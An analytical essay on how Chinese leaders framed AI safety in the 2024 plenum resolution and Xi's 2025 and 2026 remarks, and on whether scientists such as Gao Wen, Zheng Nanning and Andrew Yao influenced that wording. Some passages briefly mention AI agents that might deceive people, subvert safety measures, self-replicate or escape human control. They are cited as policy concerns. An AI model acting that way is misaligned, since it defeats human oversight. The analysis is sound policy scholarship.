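Sheehan, Ng and The Economist all cited official commentary on the plenum clause but gave rather different impressions of it. Sheehan described an "official explainer" that mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations" but did not explicitly mention the frontier risks that Western researchers discuss. Ng described study materials that stressed forward-looking prevention, called for minimising risk and described European legislation, American standards and the safety summits favourably. The Economist quoted passages about growth and the fate of mankind.

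Entry 97 contains all of this. Sheehan did not give the explainer's title, but the list of harms matches, and the three accounts almost certainly come from the same page or so of Chinese text. Counting them as three official statements would overstate how much the Party had said.

The full entry is more ordinary than The Economist's extracts suggest, though it expresses somewhat more concern than Sheehan's summary. The compilers call AI a disruptive technology with risks that are hard to predict, and they want regulators to look for loopholes and blind spots in every "disruptive innovation". They use 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, but apply it to the large models and generative AI of the day, which makes it closer to "general-purpose AI". The harms they list, none of them catastrophic in the sense used here, are changes to employment, shocks to law and social ethics, invasion of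 privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations.

Much of this entry would still make sense if another subject were substituted for AI, as Gong and Sun did with company speeches. The warning about growth at the expense of safety would read naturally in an entry on mining or chemicals. The call for prevention ahead of time closely resembles entry 95, where the compilers want national security work as a whole to move from "after-the-fact and passive response" to early warning. Climate change also bears on the fate of all mankind. The list of harms would be the hardest part to transfer to another subject, and it is also the least alarming. The sentences that sound most like fear of catastrophe are therefore the least specific to AI.

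Entry 97 could have been more explicit about loss of control. In February 2024 TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, advised AI providers to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication, self-modification, and misuse in cyberattacks or in making biological or chemical weapons. Ng noted that the document set no concrete tests for these risks, and that the first draft of a national standard based on it, in May, did not specify them at all. AI Safety in China recorded that on 17 July, the day before the Central Committee adopted the Resolution, Xinhua published an article on AI agents that might deceive people, subvert safety measures and escape human control. So Chinese already had terms for loss of control, and state media could use them. The leadership may have decided to leave them out of entry 97, or the omission may just reflect the habits of staff who had 100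 answers to write in a hurry.

The compilers' name for Britain's AI Safety Summit supports translating the clause with "safety". They call it the 人工智能安全峰会, using the same *anquan* as in the plenum clause. Much of the summit's agenda was about the most advanced models. The compilers evidently thought that China's planned oversight system belonged to the same international discussion. They also call AI *anquan* an important part of Xi's national security doctrine, so the entry uses the word to mean both safety and security.

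### The People's Daily and the internet regulator

The most explicit commentary came from the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Central Committee. Sheehan reported on an opinion article published there after the plenum, whose writer stressed the potential safety risks of large models. The writer called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for technology to make general-purpose large models safe and controllable. These proposals are much closer to what AI safety researchers in the West talk about, and they would be hard to apply to mining. However, opinion articles rank low in the paper, and Sheehan named no author. The article shows that the paper's editors considered technical research on the safety of large models an acceptable interpretation of the clause, but it doesn't show that the leaders meant it that way.

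Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, carried more weight. AI Safety in China summarised an interview he gave Xinhua on 12 August 2024 about what the plenum meant for the governance of cyberspace. On AI, he began with development, promising to strengthen China's self-reliant large models and computing power and then to guide the use of AI across industries. Safety came third, with promises of standards for safety testing and emergency response, and of measures against misuse such as leaking personal information, fabricating information and violating intellectual property.

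This is good evidence for the development-first reading, and it comes from the head of an agency that would do much of the work. Internet regulators were familiar with every harm Zhuang mentioned before ChatGPT was released. One of those harms, fabricated information, concerns content, which Sheehan thought the plenum clause excluded.

Zhuang's list is limited evidence of the safety clause's scope. The interview was about cyberspace, the subject of item 40, so Zhuang may have been explaining the generative AI clause as much as the safety clause. Regulators also tend to talk about the harms their agency already handles. And testing standards and emergency response go beyond what content control requires and fit item 51 fairly well. Ng made a related point about the CAC's existing rules, which already require developers to register their models and assess the safety of their own services, mostly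 for social stability and data security. If regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could add that to the assessment without building a new system. On this view, oversight would begin with the harms Zhuang listed and could be extended later.

### The Economist's divided elite

The Economist presented this as part of a struggle to influence Xi. Its August 2024 article, subtitled "China's elite is split over artificial intelligence", described a split between "doomers" and "accelerationists", who stress AI's benefits and want few restrictions. It counted Zhu Songchun, a Party adviser who directs a state-backed AGI programme, among the accelerationists. Zhu had compared AI's importance to that of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme to build long-range nuclear weapons. Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, had used an old Party slogan to argue that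 development, in AI as elsewhere, was China's greatest source of security. The magazine contrasted them with a group of eminent scientists who feared that AI might threaten the human race.

The magazine then described the same division among the ministries. The industry ministry had drawn attention to safety and told researchers to test models for threats to humans. The science ministry and the state economic planners preferred faster development. Most security officials, in this account, thought that falling behind America was the bigger risk. The magazine said a planned national AI law had disappeared from the government's 2024 agenda because of these disagreements. It cited as a sign of the impasse a warning from the official responsible for drafting the law against putting either safety or expediency first. He gave the warning on 11 July, a week before the Central Committee adopted the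 Resolution.

Some of this is hard to check, because the magazine did not say how it knew what most security officials thought. It probably also oversimplified the debate. It placed the science ministry among those favoring speed, but by Sheehan's account the ministry's own expert committee had called in 2021 for AI to remain "always under human control", and a vice minister from the same ministry represented China at Britain's safety summit in 2023, so the ministry may contain both views. Ng also described a senior legislative official's remarks on the AI law, possibly the same ones, but interpreted them more mildly, as a preference for using existing rules flexibly and trying out policies locally before passing a national law.

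Still, a split of this kind would explain why the drafters of the plenum clause promised a system without saying who would run it, and why they left an AI law off their list of legislation. Sheehan also found several parts of the state competing to lead on AI governance. Drafters who can't settle a dispute between ministries often choose wording that all of them can accept. "Institute oversight systems" fits this pattern, because a planner could read it as light supervision that helps industry, and a worried scientist could read it as the beginning of controls on dangerous models.

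But this explanation fits poorly with the magazine's headline. If the ministries were deadlocked in July 2024, the clause may have been a truce rather than a victory for the doomers. The Economist attributed it to Xi personally and read it as a sign that he sympathised with them. Xi presented the draft to the Central Committee and could surely have removed the line, which shows that he accepted it. The magazine relied on AI's place in item 51 and on the study guide to show that he wanted the clause because he shared the scientists' fears. But the placement is compatible with much smaller fears, and the guide is anonymous. The article does establish that people with access to the leadership were arguing that AI posed a catastrophic risk.

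### How strong a signal

Ng gave a more careful version of the concern reading in a talk later in 2024, calling the clause "one of the strongest public signals we've seen" that people at the top of the Chinese system are concerned about AI safety. Ng's comparison with earlier signals holds up well, because many of them were meant for foreigners. These included the *Global AI Governance Initiative* and the declaration China signed at Britain's summit, which dealt with risks from frontier models. Sheehan observed that China had many other reasons to sign the declaration, including fear of being left out of international rule-making. That explanation fits the Resolution less well, because the Central Committee addressed it to its own officials as a list of work to do. Diplomacy was still part of the motive, since the study guide gives leadership in global governance as one reason for the system.

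The clause could be the strongest signal so far and still be a fairly weak one. It is good evidence that the leaders saw AI as a public hazard that existing rules did not cover, but much weaker evidence that they feared mass death or a loss of control, because leaders with ordinary regulatory worries could have approved the same words. Ng did not claim otherwise, and added that it remained to be seen how the directive would be carried out.

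Sheehan concluded that the plenum text and the commentary on it "present a mixed picture". The Party seemed to see AI safety as a matter of large-scale threats to the public, and seemed to be planning to act, but it remained unclear which risks it meant and what technical or legal means it would use to reduce them. The opening of Sheehan's article is less guarded, referring to "mounting evidence" that China shares the concern about catastrophic risk, because it also draws on years of papers and public statements by Chinese scientists.

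Sheehan also said the government's intentions would become clearer if regulators required developers to test their models for particular dangers, drawing on evaluations that several Chinese laboratories were already carrying out. Creating a body like the British and American AI safety institutes would be a stronger sign, and its mission and powers would show what the government was worried about. Rumours of such an institute had circulated throughout 2024, but by late August the government had made no official statement about one.

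## What Xi's 2025 remarks added to those of 2018

On 25 April 2025, eight months after Sheehan wrote, the Politburo devoted a whole study session to AI. The plenum's drafters had written only half a sentence on AI safety, but Xinhua's readout of the session included a full paragraph on AI risk and attributed the words to Xi. Much of the concern reading depends on what was new in that paragraph, and judging that requires reading both the rest of the readout and the 2018 readout.

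The session's official subject was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI. "Supervision" translates *jianguan*, the term used in the plenum clause. Xinhua's Chinese headline omitted it and mentioned self-reliance, applications and orderly development. The agency's English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), also left self-reliance and applications out of its title, so foreign readers saw a milder headline than Chinese readers did.

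### The readout, paragraph by paragraph

The readout has eight paragraphs. The first gives the subject and sums up Xi's message that China should use its "whole-of-nation" system, rely on itself, concentrate on applications, and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction". Kristy Loke explained in DigiChina's forum that under the whole-of-nation approach the state provides money and organisation but acknowledges that the market has to deliver the breakthroughs. The second paragraph records Zheng Nanning's lecture, and the other six report Xi's speech.

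Xi began by calling AI a strategic technology and praising China's progress, then admitted to weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. The translation by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to which DigiChina referred its readers, does not include that admission. Those readers would have seen Xi urge officials to face "disparities" without learning which ones. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which presents the Chinese and English side by side, includes the admission, which makes clear that Xi meant China's technical shortcomings.

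In the same paragraph, Xi called for efforts to "improve AI regulatory mechanisms". Nine months earlier, the Central Committee had promised to *establish* a system for AI safety. Xi was more likely referring to AI regulation in general, including the existing rules on content and algorithms, than to that system. Taken literally, the change of verb would mean that the system now existed and only needed improving, but ChinaTalk's contributor found little sign of it.

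Xi next called for research breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, and for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. He wanted China to build an "autonomous" and "controllable" system of AI hardware and software, meaning one free of troublesome dependence on foreigners. He also wanted AI to bring about a "paradigm shift" in scientific research. Johanna Costigan found that phrase in a People's Daily article from the previous month, where it referred variously to the limits of human wisdom, the upgrading of traditional industries and AI systems themselves, so analysts can't infer much from it about what Xi had in mind.

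The third paragraph of the speech is about industry. Xi listed China's advantages (data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market) and asked for innovation led by companies, with universities, research institutes and users taking part. In the fourth paragraph, he promised support through intellectual property rules, taxation, government procurement and finance, and called for AI education at every stage of schooling.

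He turned to risk only in the fifth. He said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities for development and also unprecedented risks and challenges. He said China must therefore speed up work on laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines. It must also build systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. Xinhua reported no other remarks by him on the subject.

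Xi ended the speech with international cooperation. He called AI a potential "international public good", offered to help Global South countries build their technical abilities, and wanted a widely accepted framework of global rules soon.

One of the six paragraphs on the speech covers risk. It is the shortest, with about 13% of the Chinese characters. The paragraph on international cooperation, which includes training programmes for developing countries, is longer. If having a separate paragraph proves that risk is a high priority, it proves the same of those programmes.

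Analysts who weren't looking for safety language paid little attention to the paragraph on risk. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, picked out the passages on chips, on spreading AI through the economy and on cooperation abroad. He called the session more bad news for Nvidia, the American chipmaker, and translated the risk paragraph without comment. *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), a note by the consultancy Trivium China, put regulation fourth in a list of five things Xi had asked for. It predicted a wave of government support for AI, some of which local officials would waste because they were afraid of missing out.

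### Side by side with 2018

The Politburo held its earlier session on AI on 31 October 2018, a little over a year after China published its national plan for AI development. Xinhua's readout of that session, translated by DigiChina in *Translation* (2018), is the obvious text to compare with Xi's 2025 remarks.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Official subject | Current status and trends of AI development | Strengthening the development and supervision of AI |
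| Place of risk in the speech | Two sentences near the end of the last of four paragraphs | The fifth of six paragraphs |
| Aim | AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable | The same |
| Description of the risks | "Potential" | "Unprecedented" |
| Measures | Analyse and prevent risks; study legal, ethical and social issues; improve laws and ethical principles | Speed up laws, policies, norms and ethical guidelines; build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
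| What the measures protect | The people's interests and national security | Not stated |
| Kinds of AI named | Deep learning, among others | None |
| AGI, or any specific danger | None | None |
| International cooperation | None | A full paragraph |

The official subject of the study session changed in an important way that most commentators overlooked. The Politburo met in 2018 to study how AI was developing, and in 2025 to study both its development and its regulation. An official subject is harder to dismiss as padding than a sentence deep in a speech, because it defines what the lecturer and the members are there to discuss.

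The 2025 paragraph on risk is about as long as the two sentences on risk, law and ethics in 2018, at 74 words in English translation compared with 75. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou observed that a whole paragraph is unusual and that high-level documents often deal with safety in a sentence or two, but the change from 2018 is smaller than the new layout suggests. Xinhua shortened the rest of its summary of Xi's speech, which went from roughly 1,000 English words to fewer than 600, so the share devoted to risk rose from about 7% to about 13%. These figures are rough because different people translated the two texts, but they suggest that the drafters gave risk more prominence without giving it more room. The drafters probably thought this part was necessary, since they kept it at full length while cutting almost half of the speech.

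The cuts in the 2025 remarks included a long passage on using AI in schools, hospitals, elder care, smart cities and policing. In 2018 the sentences on risk had come at the end of that passage, almost as an afterthought.

In 2018 Xi said that precautions were meant to protect the people's interests and national security. In 2025 he described the risks more strongly but did not say what was at stake, so it is harder to tell which dangers he meant.

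### The argument from novelty

The case that the 2025 session shows growing concern can be put like this:

1. In April 2025 Xi spoke of AI risk in terms that China's leaders had not used before.
2. The Party changes its wording deliberately, so new wording reflects a new judgement.
3. The new judgement is that AI's risks are more serious than the leaders had previously thought.
4. Therefore the leaders were more concerned about AI risk in April 2025 than they had been before.

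Scott Singer, Wagner and Zhou all reasoned along these lines, though no contributor to DigiChina's forum set out the argument in these steps. The argument is sensible and its conclusion is modest, since leaders can be more concerned than before and still not very concerned, or concerned about something other than catastrophe. Singer went further. He took the readout as recognition of "substantial risks from powerful AI models", although Xi is not reported to have mentioned models of any kind, and he expected "imminent regulatory action".

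The first premise needs the most checking, because it makes a historical claim that older documents can refute.

### Was "unprecedented" a first?

Wagner and Zhou wrote that the Chinese leadership had never before described AI risks as "unprecedented". AI Safety in China made a slightly different claim, that the Chinese government had never before used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI. Both claims come from Concordia AI, so they are not independent.

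Nine months earlier, an official text had come very close to the phrase. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), issued at the July 2024 World AI Conference, says that rapid progress in AI has brought "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics". The newsletter's claim is therefore correct only if it depends on the exact word "risks". Wagner and Zhou's version is easier to defend, because a conference declaration is not a statement by the Politburo. Both claims are narrowly accurate, but they could easily give readers the false impression that Chinese officials first called the dangers of AI unprecedented in April 2025.

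The declaration also matters for the third premise. After calling AI's challenges unprecedented, it turns to AI safety and singles out data security and privacy. It later covers hacking, disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, but not systems escaping human control. So an official text could call AI's challenges unprecedented and then deal mostly with ordinary ones. The result of the worked example above depended on how likely leaders without catastrophic fears would be to use the word "unprecedented". The declaration is a single case, but it supports a high estimate of that likelihood.

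Earlier statements had come close in meaning. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". In a November 2024 message to an internet conference in Wuzhen, Xi said that emerging technologies such as AI had brought "a series of unpredictable risks and challenges", according to the ministry's summary, *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulations to the Opening Ceremony* (2024). "Unprecedented" doesn't obviously express more worry than "unpredictable", because people can prepare for a new danger if it is foreseeable but can't do much about one that nobody can predict.

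Starting the comparison in 2018 therefore makes the change look more sudden than it was. The language clearly escalated from "potential risks" in 2018 to "unprecedented risks" in 2025, but only an adjective changed between Xi's own words of November 2024 and those of April 2025. If the leaders' view of AI did shift, most of the change in language had probably happened by the end of 2024.

Singer's claim that Xi himself had never acknowledged AI safety concerns so directly is better supported than the claims about the leadership or the government. The Wuzhen message was a greeting to a conference and dealt with emerging technologies as a group. In April 2025, Xi spoke to the Politburo about AI alone, in a session on how to regulate it. Singer's claim also does not depend on any one word.

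In July 2026, a little over a year after the study session, Xi told the World AI Conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Full text*, official English version). In DigiChina's 2026 forum, Rebecca Arcesati called this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

### An old formula and a Chinese pun

A phrase that is new to AI policy may still be old Party language, which would weaken the second premise. Hu Jintao's report to the 2007 Party congress described a changing world that brought China "unprecedented opportunities as well as unprecedented challenges". Xi's sentence has the same construction, with AI as its subject. By the substitution test used earlier, it is boilerplate, and a drafter who wanted a respectable opening for a paragraph on risk could easily have found it.

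Hu also said that the opportunities outweighed the challenges, a reassurance that the 2025 readout does not include. The difference is small and does not support strong conclusions, because five of the six paragraphs of Xi's speech make clear that he thought AI worth having.

The Chinese wording is also less symmetrical than most translations. For the opportunities Xinhua used 前所未有, the common expression for "unprecedented", literally "never before existing". For the risks it used 前所未遇, "never before encountered", whose last character also occurs in the word for "opportunity" (机遇) earlier in the sentence. The drafters may have wanted to distinguish wholly new risks from risks that China hasn't met yet, but they may equally have wanted to avoid repetition and echo 机遇. Xinhua's English version kept the variation, with "unprecedented" opportunities and risks "not seen before", so the phrase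 "unprecedented risks" doesn't appear in it.

The sentence still has some significance, since Xi could have said "potential risks" again and didn't. But it is weak evidence that leaders had formed a new judgement by April 2025, because officials with roughly the same views as the year before could easily have produced it.

### Monitoring, early warning and emergency response

The three systems Xi asked for are better evidence because they are more specific than earlier high-level language. They also suggest a change in attitude since the 2018 call to analyse and prevent potential risks. One of the three is emergency response, which is needed only if prevention fails, so the request allows for that possibility.

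Wagner and Zhou thought the exact phrase was new but found similar mechanisms in China's 2021 ethics guidelines for AI and in the National Emergency Response Plan, which the government had revised in February 2025, two months before the session. The emergency plan suggests that Xi may have been extending to AI what the state already does for floods and chemical spills. The plenum's drafters had placed AI in the same item as disaster relief and workplace accidents, and emergency planners then took it up. ChinaTalk's contributor saw a closer resemblance to papers from China's new AI safety association. If the phrase did come from emergency planning, it would be less original but more practical, since it would come with existing officials and procedures.

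Xi repeated only one of the two new pieces of language in his July 2026 speech, his most prominent on AI since the 2025 remarks. He again called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time recommending them to the world. He did not repeat "unprecedented risks", which had drawn most of the attention in 2025, and spoke instead of AI's "inherent and secondary risks". The official English text does contain "unprecedented", but Xi applied it to a period of active innovation.

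### One text, several baselines

The specialists in the 2025 forum drew different conclusions from the study session, mostly because they compared the readout with different things. Singer saw an "apparent shift" on safety, while Helen Toner was most struck by the consistency with past messaging. Loke wrote that the session confirmed an existing strategy, and Paul Triolo ended with "game on for AI supremacy". They hardly disagreed about the facts of the text. Singer began with adoption and self-sufficiency, and Wagner and Zhou pointed out that calls for safe, reliable and controllable AI were not new. Toner noted the leaders' high regard for AI and the flurry of new rules for generative AI outside the session.

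Wagner and Zhou compared the 2025 remarks with earlier Chinese language on AI safety. The 2025 wording is stronger and more detailed, which suggested "elevated concern" to them, but they concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. This is the most careful judgement in the forum. It also fits the earlier texts, in which Chinese officials moved by small steps from describing risks as "potential" to "unpredictable" to "unprecedented" while their stated aim stayed the same.

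Singer compared the risk paragraph with the rest of the speech and found that a strong statement about danger stands out "against this backdrop of technological acceleration". That is fair, but the same contrast can support the opposite reading. If five of the six paragraphs are about growth, research, talent and influence abroad, then those topics are the main message and the risk paragraph is the exception. Loke and Triolo more or less took this view, and neither discussed the sentence about unprecedented risks. Loke found no change from China's strategy before DeepSeek's success. She traced the stress on applications to Xi's 2020 guidance that economic needs should help to set the priorities of science and technology.

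Triolo read the demand for home-grown chips and software as a direct response to American technology controls, including a planned rule that would have let Washington influence where other countries could develop and use advanced AI. Bishop read the closing paragraph on international cooperation in the same way. Kevin Neville argued that China was doing what governments everywhere do when faced with economic volatility and technological change. On that view, little in the session needs a specifically Chinese explanation, although Neville too detected "sharpened urgency".

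Toner compared the 2025 readout with what had happened in AI since 2018, including ChatGPT, reasoning models, AI agents and routine talk of superintelligence in Silicon Valley. The readout mentions none of these, although a Politburo following that debate closely might have been expected to mention some. In the 2018 readout, Xi named deep learning, human-machine cooperation and autonomous operation as new features of AI. Xinhua had therefore been willing to print his technical terms at least once, which weakens the objection that such summaries are always general. The readout became vaguer about AI as the technology became far more capable. With only two sessions to compare, this could be an accident of drafting, and the 2018 speech may have borrowed its vocabulary from the previous year's national AI plan. Still, the change is a better argument for Toner's view than the lack of any mention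 of AGI alone.

Earlier Chinese statements are the right baseline for judging whether the leaders had become more concerned about AI risk, and the evidence suggests a modest increase. The rest of the speech is more useful for judging how much that concern weighed against their other aims. Toner's baseline helps with judging whether they shared the worries of Western AI safety researchers, and the readout offers almost no evidence that they did. Singer and Toner could both be right, because Xi's strongest words on AI risk so far could still be surprisingly mild for someone who had been following the field.

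Another weakness of looking for novelty is that specialists tend to find it in their own subject. AI Safety in China found something new in the language on risk. ChinaTalk's contributor thought the emphasis on applications was newly prominent and the passage on international engagement wholly new. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, a newsletter's summary and translation, pointed to industrial policy, saying the top leadership had for the first time explicitly endorsed giving companies the leading role in AI innovation. All of these may be correct. But a text written seven years after its only predecessor, about a technology that had changed enormously, was bound to contain many new phrases, so a new phrase about risk is not strong evidence that the leadership had changed its mind about safety in particular.

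The forum's contributors disagreed about what would follow. Singer thought the call for laws and monitoring systems meant that regulation was imminent, and Geopolitechs also expected more rules in the coming years. Wagner and Zhou doubted that Xi's words would change the pace much, since the agencies that write standards already had detailed work plans. New rules alone could not settle the disagreement, because some were coming anyway. A better test would be to check the agencies' schedules from before 25 April 2025 for whether AI safety rules arrived early or unscheduled ones appeared.

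## Whether safety-minded scientists shaped the leaders' words

Neither the plenum's drafters nor Xi named the AI dangers that worried them, so some analysts try to infer these dangers by looking at who advises the leadership. Several of China's most eminent scientists fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the leaders appear to listen to them. Xi's language in 2025 also resembled the scientists' in places. These analysts argue that when he spoke of "unprecedented risks", he probably meant roughly what the scientists mean.

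ChinaTalk's contributor came closest to saying outright that safety-minded scientists shaped the leaders' words, writing that the thinking of experts such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan was clearly "finding resonance at the very top of the Party hierarchy". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the Carnegie Endowment's study of CnAISDA, made a similar claim more cautiously. The general idea is plausible because, as Sheehan explained, academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies and have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, while Chinese business leaders have a weaker one. But leaders can meet scientists and use their phrases without discussing catastrophe or sharing the scientists' fears.

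### The two lecturers

Gao Wen, a computer scientist who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, gave the lecture at the Politburo's first AI session in October 2018. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of AGI. They argued that a system able to improve itself might set off an "intelligence explosion" and far surpass human abilities, and that the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures.

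The paper came out about three years after the lecture, so it can't show what the Politburo heard in 2018 or that Party staff chose Gao for his worries. It also isn't a very well-developed plan. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Chinese experts' public statements, the paper is meandering and sometimes confused. Gao and his colleagues first propose evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but a paragraph later they call this extremely difficult and suggest that only simulating a whole human brain would work. By July 2024 Gao was describing AGI as a distant possibility.

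Two months before the 2025 study session, the People's Daily printed Gao's article *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, in which he called AI "a strategic high ground in great power competition". The full Chinese text, reposted by the website Laoyaoba, ends with six recommendations. The first five are about core technology, computing power, open-source AI, industrial applications and exchanges abroad. The last is about ethics and safety, and it lists data security, biased algorithms, privacy and intellectual property. Gao called for research on controlling the risks of large models but did not mention loss of control. Elsewhere he wrote that whoever first achieves a breakthrough in "strong AI" will hold the initiative in future development.

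The article is weak evidence of what Gao privately fears, because its subtitle presents it as an explanation of Xi's thinking on AI. But it shows how contact between scientists and leaders can work. Gao, who had written about an AI catastrophe, got space in the Party's main newspaper and used it to explain Xi's priorities.

Zheng Nanning, who lectured in April 2025, had said less about catastrophe than Gao. ChinaTalk's contributor found that in earlier remarks he had called AI a double-edged sword. He had said that people had used technology in the past to "stymie societal development and even cause disasters for humanity", and had wanted philosophers and lawyers to help deal with AI's risks. But from 2016 to at least 2021 he also listed three great challenges for the field, including the goal of giving machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour. Zhang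 Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has by contrast warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness".

Three months after the study session, Zheng sounded more worried. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the July 2025 World AI Conference reported that he devoted one slide of his keynote speech to safety and governance. He argued that AI was already showing an ability to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that rushing to deploy AI might give companies or countries a temporary advantage, but would probably weaken human oversight. Concordia AI noted that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced models.

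Zheng may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, or he may have formed the view later or felt freer to express it once Xi had called the risks unprecedented. The essay on Chinese experts suggests that most of them avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable room to speak where the leaders haven't settled on a view. It also suggests that some may discuss AI safety largely to join a global class of farsighted technologists, and that this is more likely when their interest is recent and less substantive. Zheng's discussion fits that description, since it was a single slide three months after Xi raised the subject.

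### What the choice of Zheng suggests

Helen Toner and ChinaTalk's contributor drew opposite conclusions from the Party's choice of lecturer. Toner wrote in DigiChina's 2025 forum that Zheng was an "old-school" researcher from outside the areas that were then booming. She took this as further evidence that the Politburo had no special interest in large language models, agents or AGI. ChinaTalk's contributor thought Xi's chosen AI experts seemed more like China's counterparts to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton than to Yann LeCun. All three pioneered modern AI, but Bengio and Hinton warn that it might destroy humanity, while LeCun dismisses the idea.

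On the evidence of April 2025, the comparison with Bengio and Hinton was too strong, because many scientists who don't expect a catastrophe call AI a double-edged sword. Zheng's July speech makes the comparison seem more plausible. It also seems to weaken Toner's inference, because most of it was about AI systems that understand goals, make plans and work with other agents, which go well beyond traditional computer vision. The Party also tended to choose people from Zheng's field. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is a translated lecture on AI, given to the national legislature's Standing Committee by another professor of computer vision and pattern recognition. The choice of Zheng may therefore reflect seniority more than a lack of interest in newer work.

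The way Party staff prepare these sessions also counts against the idea that a lecturer changes the leaders' minds. If they pick an expert "to bring exactly what Xi expects", as ChinaTalk's contributor put it, the choice is evidence of what Xi already thinks. But then analysts have to consider what each lecturer was known for beforehand. Gao had not yet published his AGI paper when he lectured in 2018, and Zheng had not yet spoken publicly about losing control of AI when he lectured in April 2025.

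### Yao, Xue and other visitors

Andrew Yao is the clearest case of a scientist who both fears catastrophe and enjoys Xi's favour. In June 2024 Xi sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. A few weeks later, Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He had been raising such concerns in public since about 2020, so the letter shows that he had kept Xi's goodwill despite his warnings, which matters in a system where people can lose it easily. But Xi could praise Yao's research and teaching without accepting his forecasts.

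Yao has also spoken to the leadership in person. In July 2025 he and Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. According to Concordia AI, the official account records the guests as saying that AI's opportunities come with challenges, but doesn't specify which risks they discussed. The meeting took place three months after the study session, so it can't have influenced what Xi said there.

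Xue Lan probably has the best access. Singer and colleagues call him an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He has also lectured at three Politburo study sessions, though never on AI. His most recent lecture, in 2019, was on emergency management.

People with other priorities also have access to China's leaders. In the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi and the premier, Li Qiang. If meeting Xi were enough to pass on one's views, analysts could just as well read Liang's views into the study session. Singer and colleagues themselves describe the CnAISDA group as a minority in Chinese AI policy, and think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions.

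Some evidence suggests that the scientists' concerns had spread beyond their own circle. Singer and colleagues identify the writer of the 2024 People's Daily article on "frontier safety technology" as a senior official in Jiangsu province. The official had evidently learned this language and thought it suitable for explaining the plenum clause, although a provincial official's use of it is only limited evidence about the Politburo.

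### Early warning for AI and for landslides

Even if nobody outside the room knows what the scientists told the leaders, the leaders' wording might reveal it. ChinaTalk's contributor thought Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response echoed a paper that CnAISDA circulated at its launch in Paris in February 2025, ten weeks before the study session.

In the English version, the association proposes that scientists and governments set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. For example, a developer might have to raise the alarm if a system exceeded a measured level of skill at designing pathogens. This is a specific idea from AI safety research, so if Xi had used it, that would be strong evidence that safety-minded scientists had influenced him.

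But the Chinese version, which Singer and colleagues reproduce below the English, contains no thresholds. In that passage, the association asks only for early warning (进行预警) about such systems and doesn't mention monitoring or emergency response. Xi didn't mention thresholds or catastrophic risk. The two Chinese texts have little in common here except the word *yujing* (预警), "early warning".

Chinese officials often use that phrase. In July 2024, the plenum's drafters had already called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" for biosafety and biosecurity, in the same item of the Resolution as the clause on AI. According to *AI Safety in China #19*, Xi had also brought up AI at a Politburo study session on "constructing a safer China" on 28 February 2025. Xi's staff could therefore have found the phrase without CnAISDA's paper.

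Two events on the same day in 2026 show how ordinary the language is. On 17 July, Xi recommended his three systems for AI to the World AI Conference, and a hillside collapsed in Pengshui, Chongqing, burying a number of people. A Chinese newspaper page headlined *2026世界人工智能大会机器人亮点纷呈* (2026), about the robots at the conference, also carried Xi's instructions on the landslide. He told officials to "strengthen monitoring and early warning" (加强监测预警), and the national disaster committee activated an emergency response.

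Xue had lectured the Politburo on emergency management and had also signed warnings about AI catastrophe, so he could have supplied the language out of either concern. Even if he personally suggested all three systems to Xi's staff, the staff might have been following his advice on disasters in general.

The scientists may have had more influence over what the phrase later came to mean. When a leader's phrase is vague, experts can propose something much more specific while claiming to carry out his wishes. In a later report described in *AI Safety in China #24*, the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the internet regulator, proposed cross-border early warning and emergency protocols for catastrophic AI risks that would let governments suspend risky experiments and stop companies from deploying a model. Xi also tied early warning more closely to AI in 2026, placing it in the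 same sentence as preventing malicious use and keeping AI "always under human control".

### Who called what a public good

The phrase "public good" is a better test because it is less common and the scientists used it first. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of its benefits and one person's use leaves no less for others. AI safety fits this definition well. If a laboratory in Beijing published a way to stop models deceiving their testers, people in California would be safer too.

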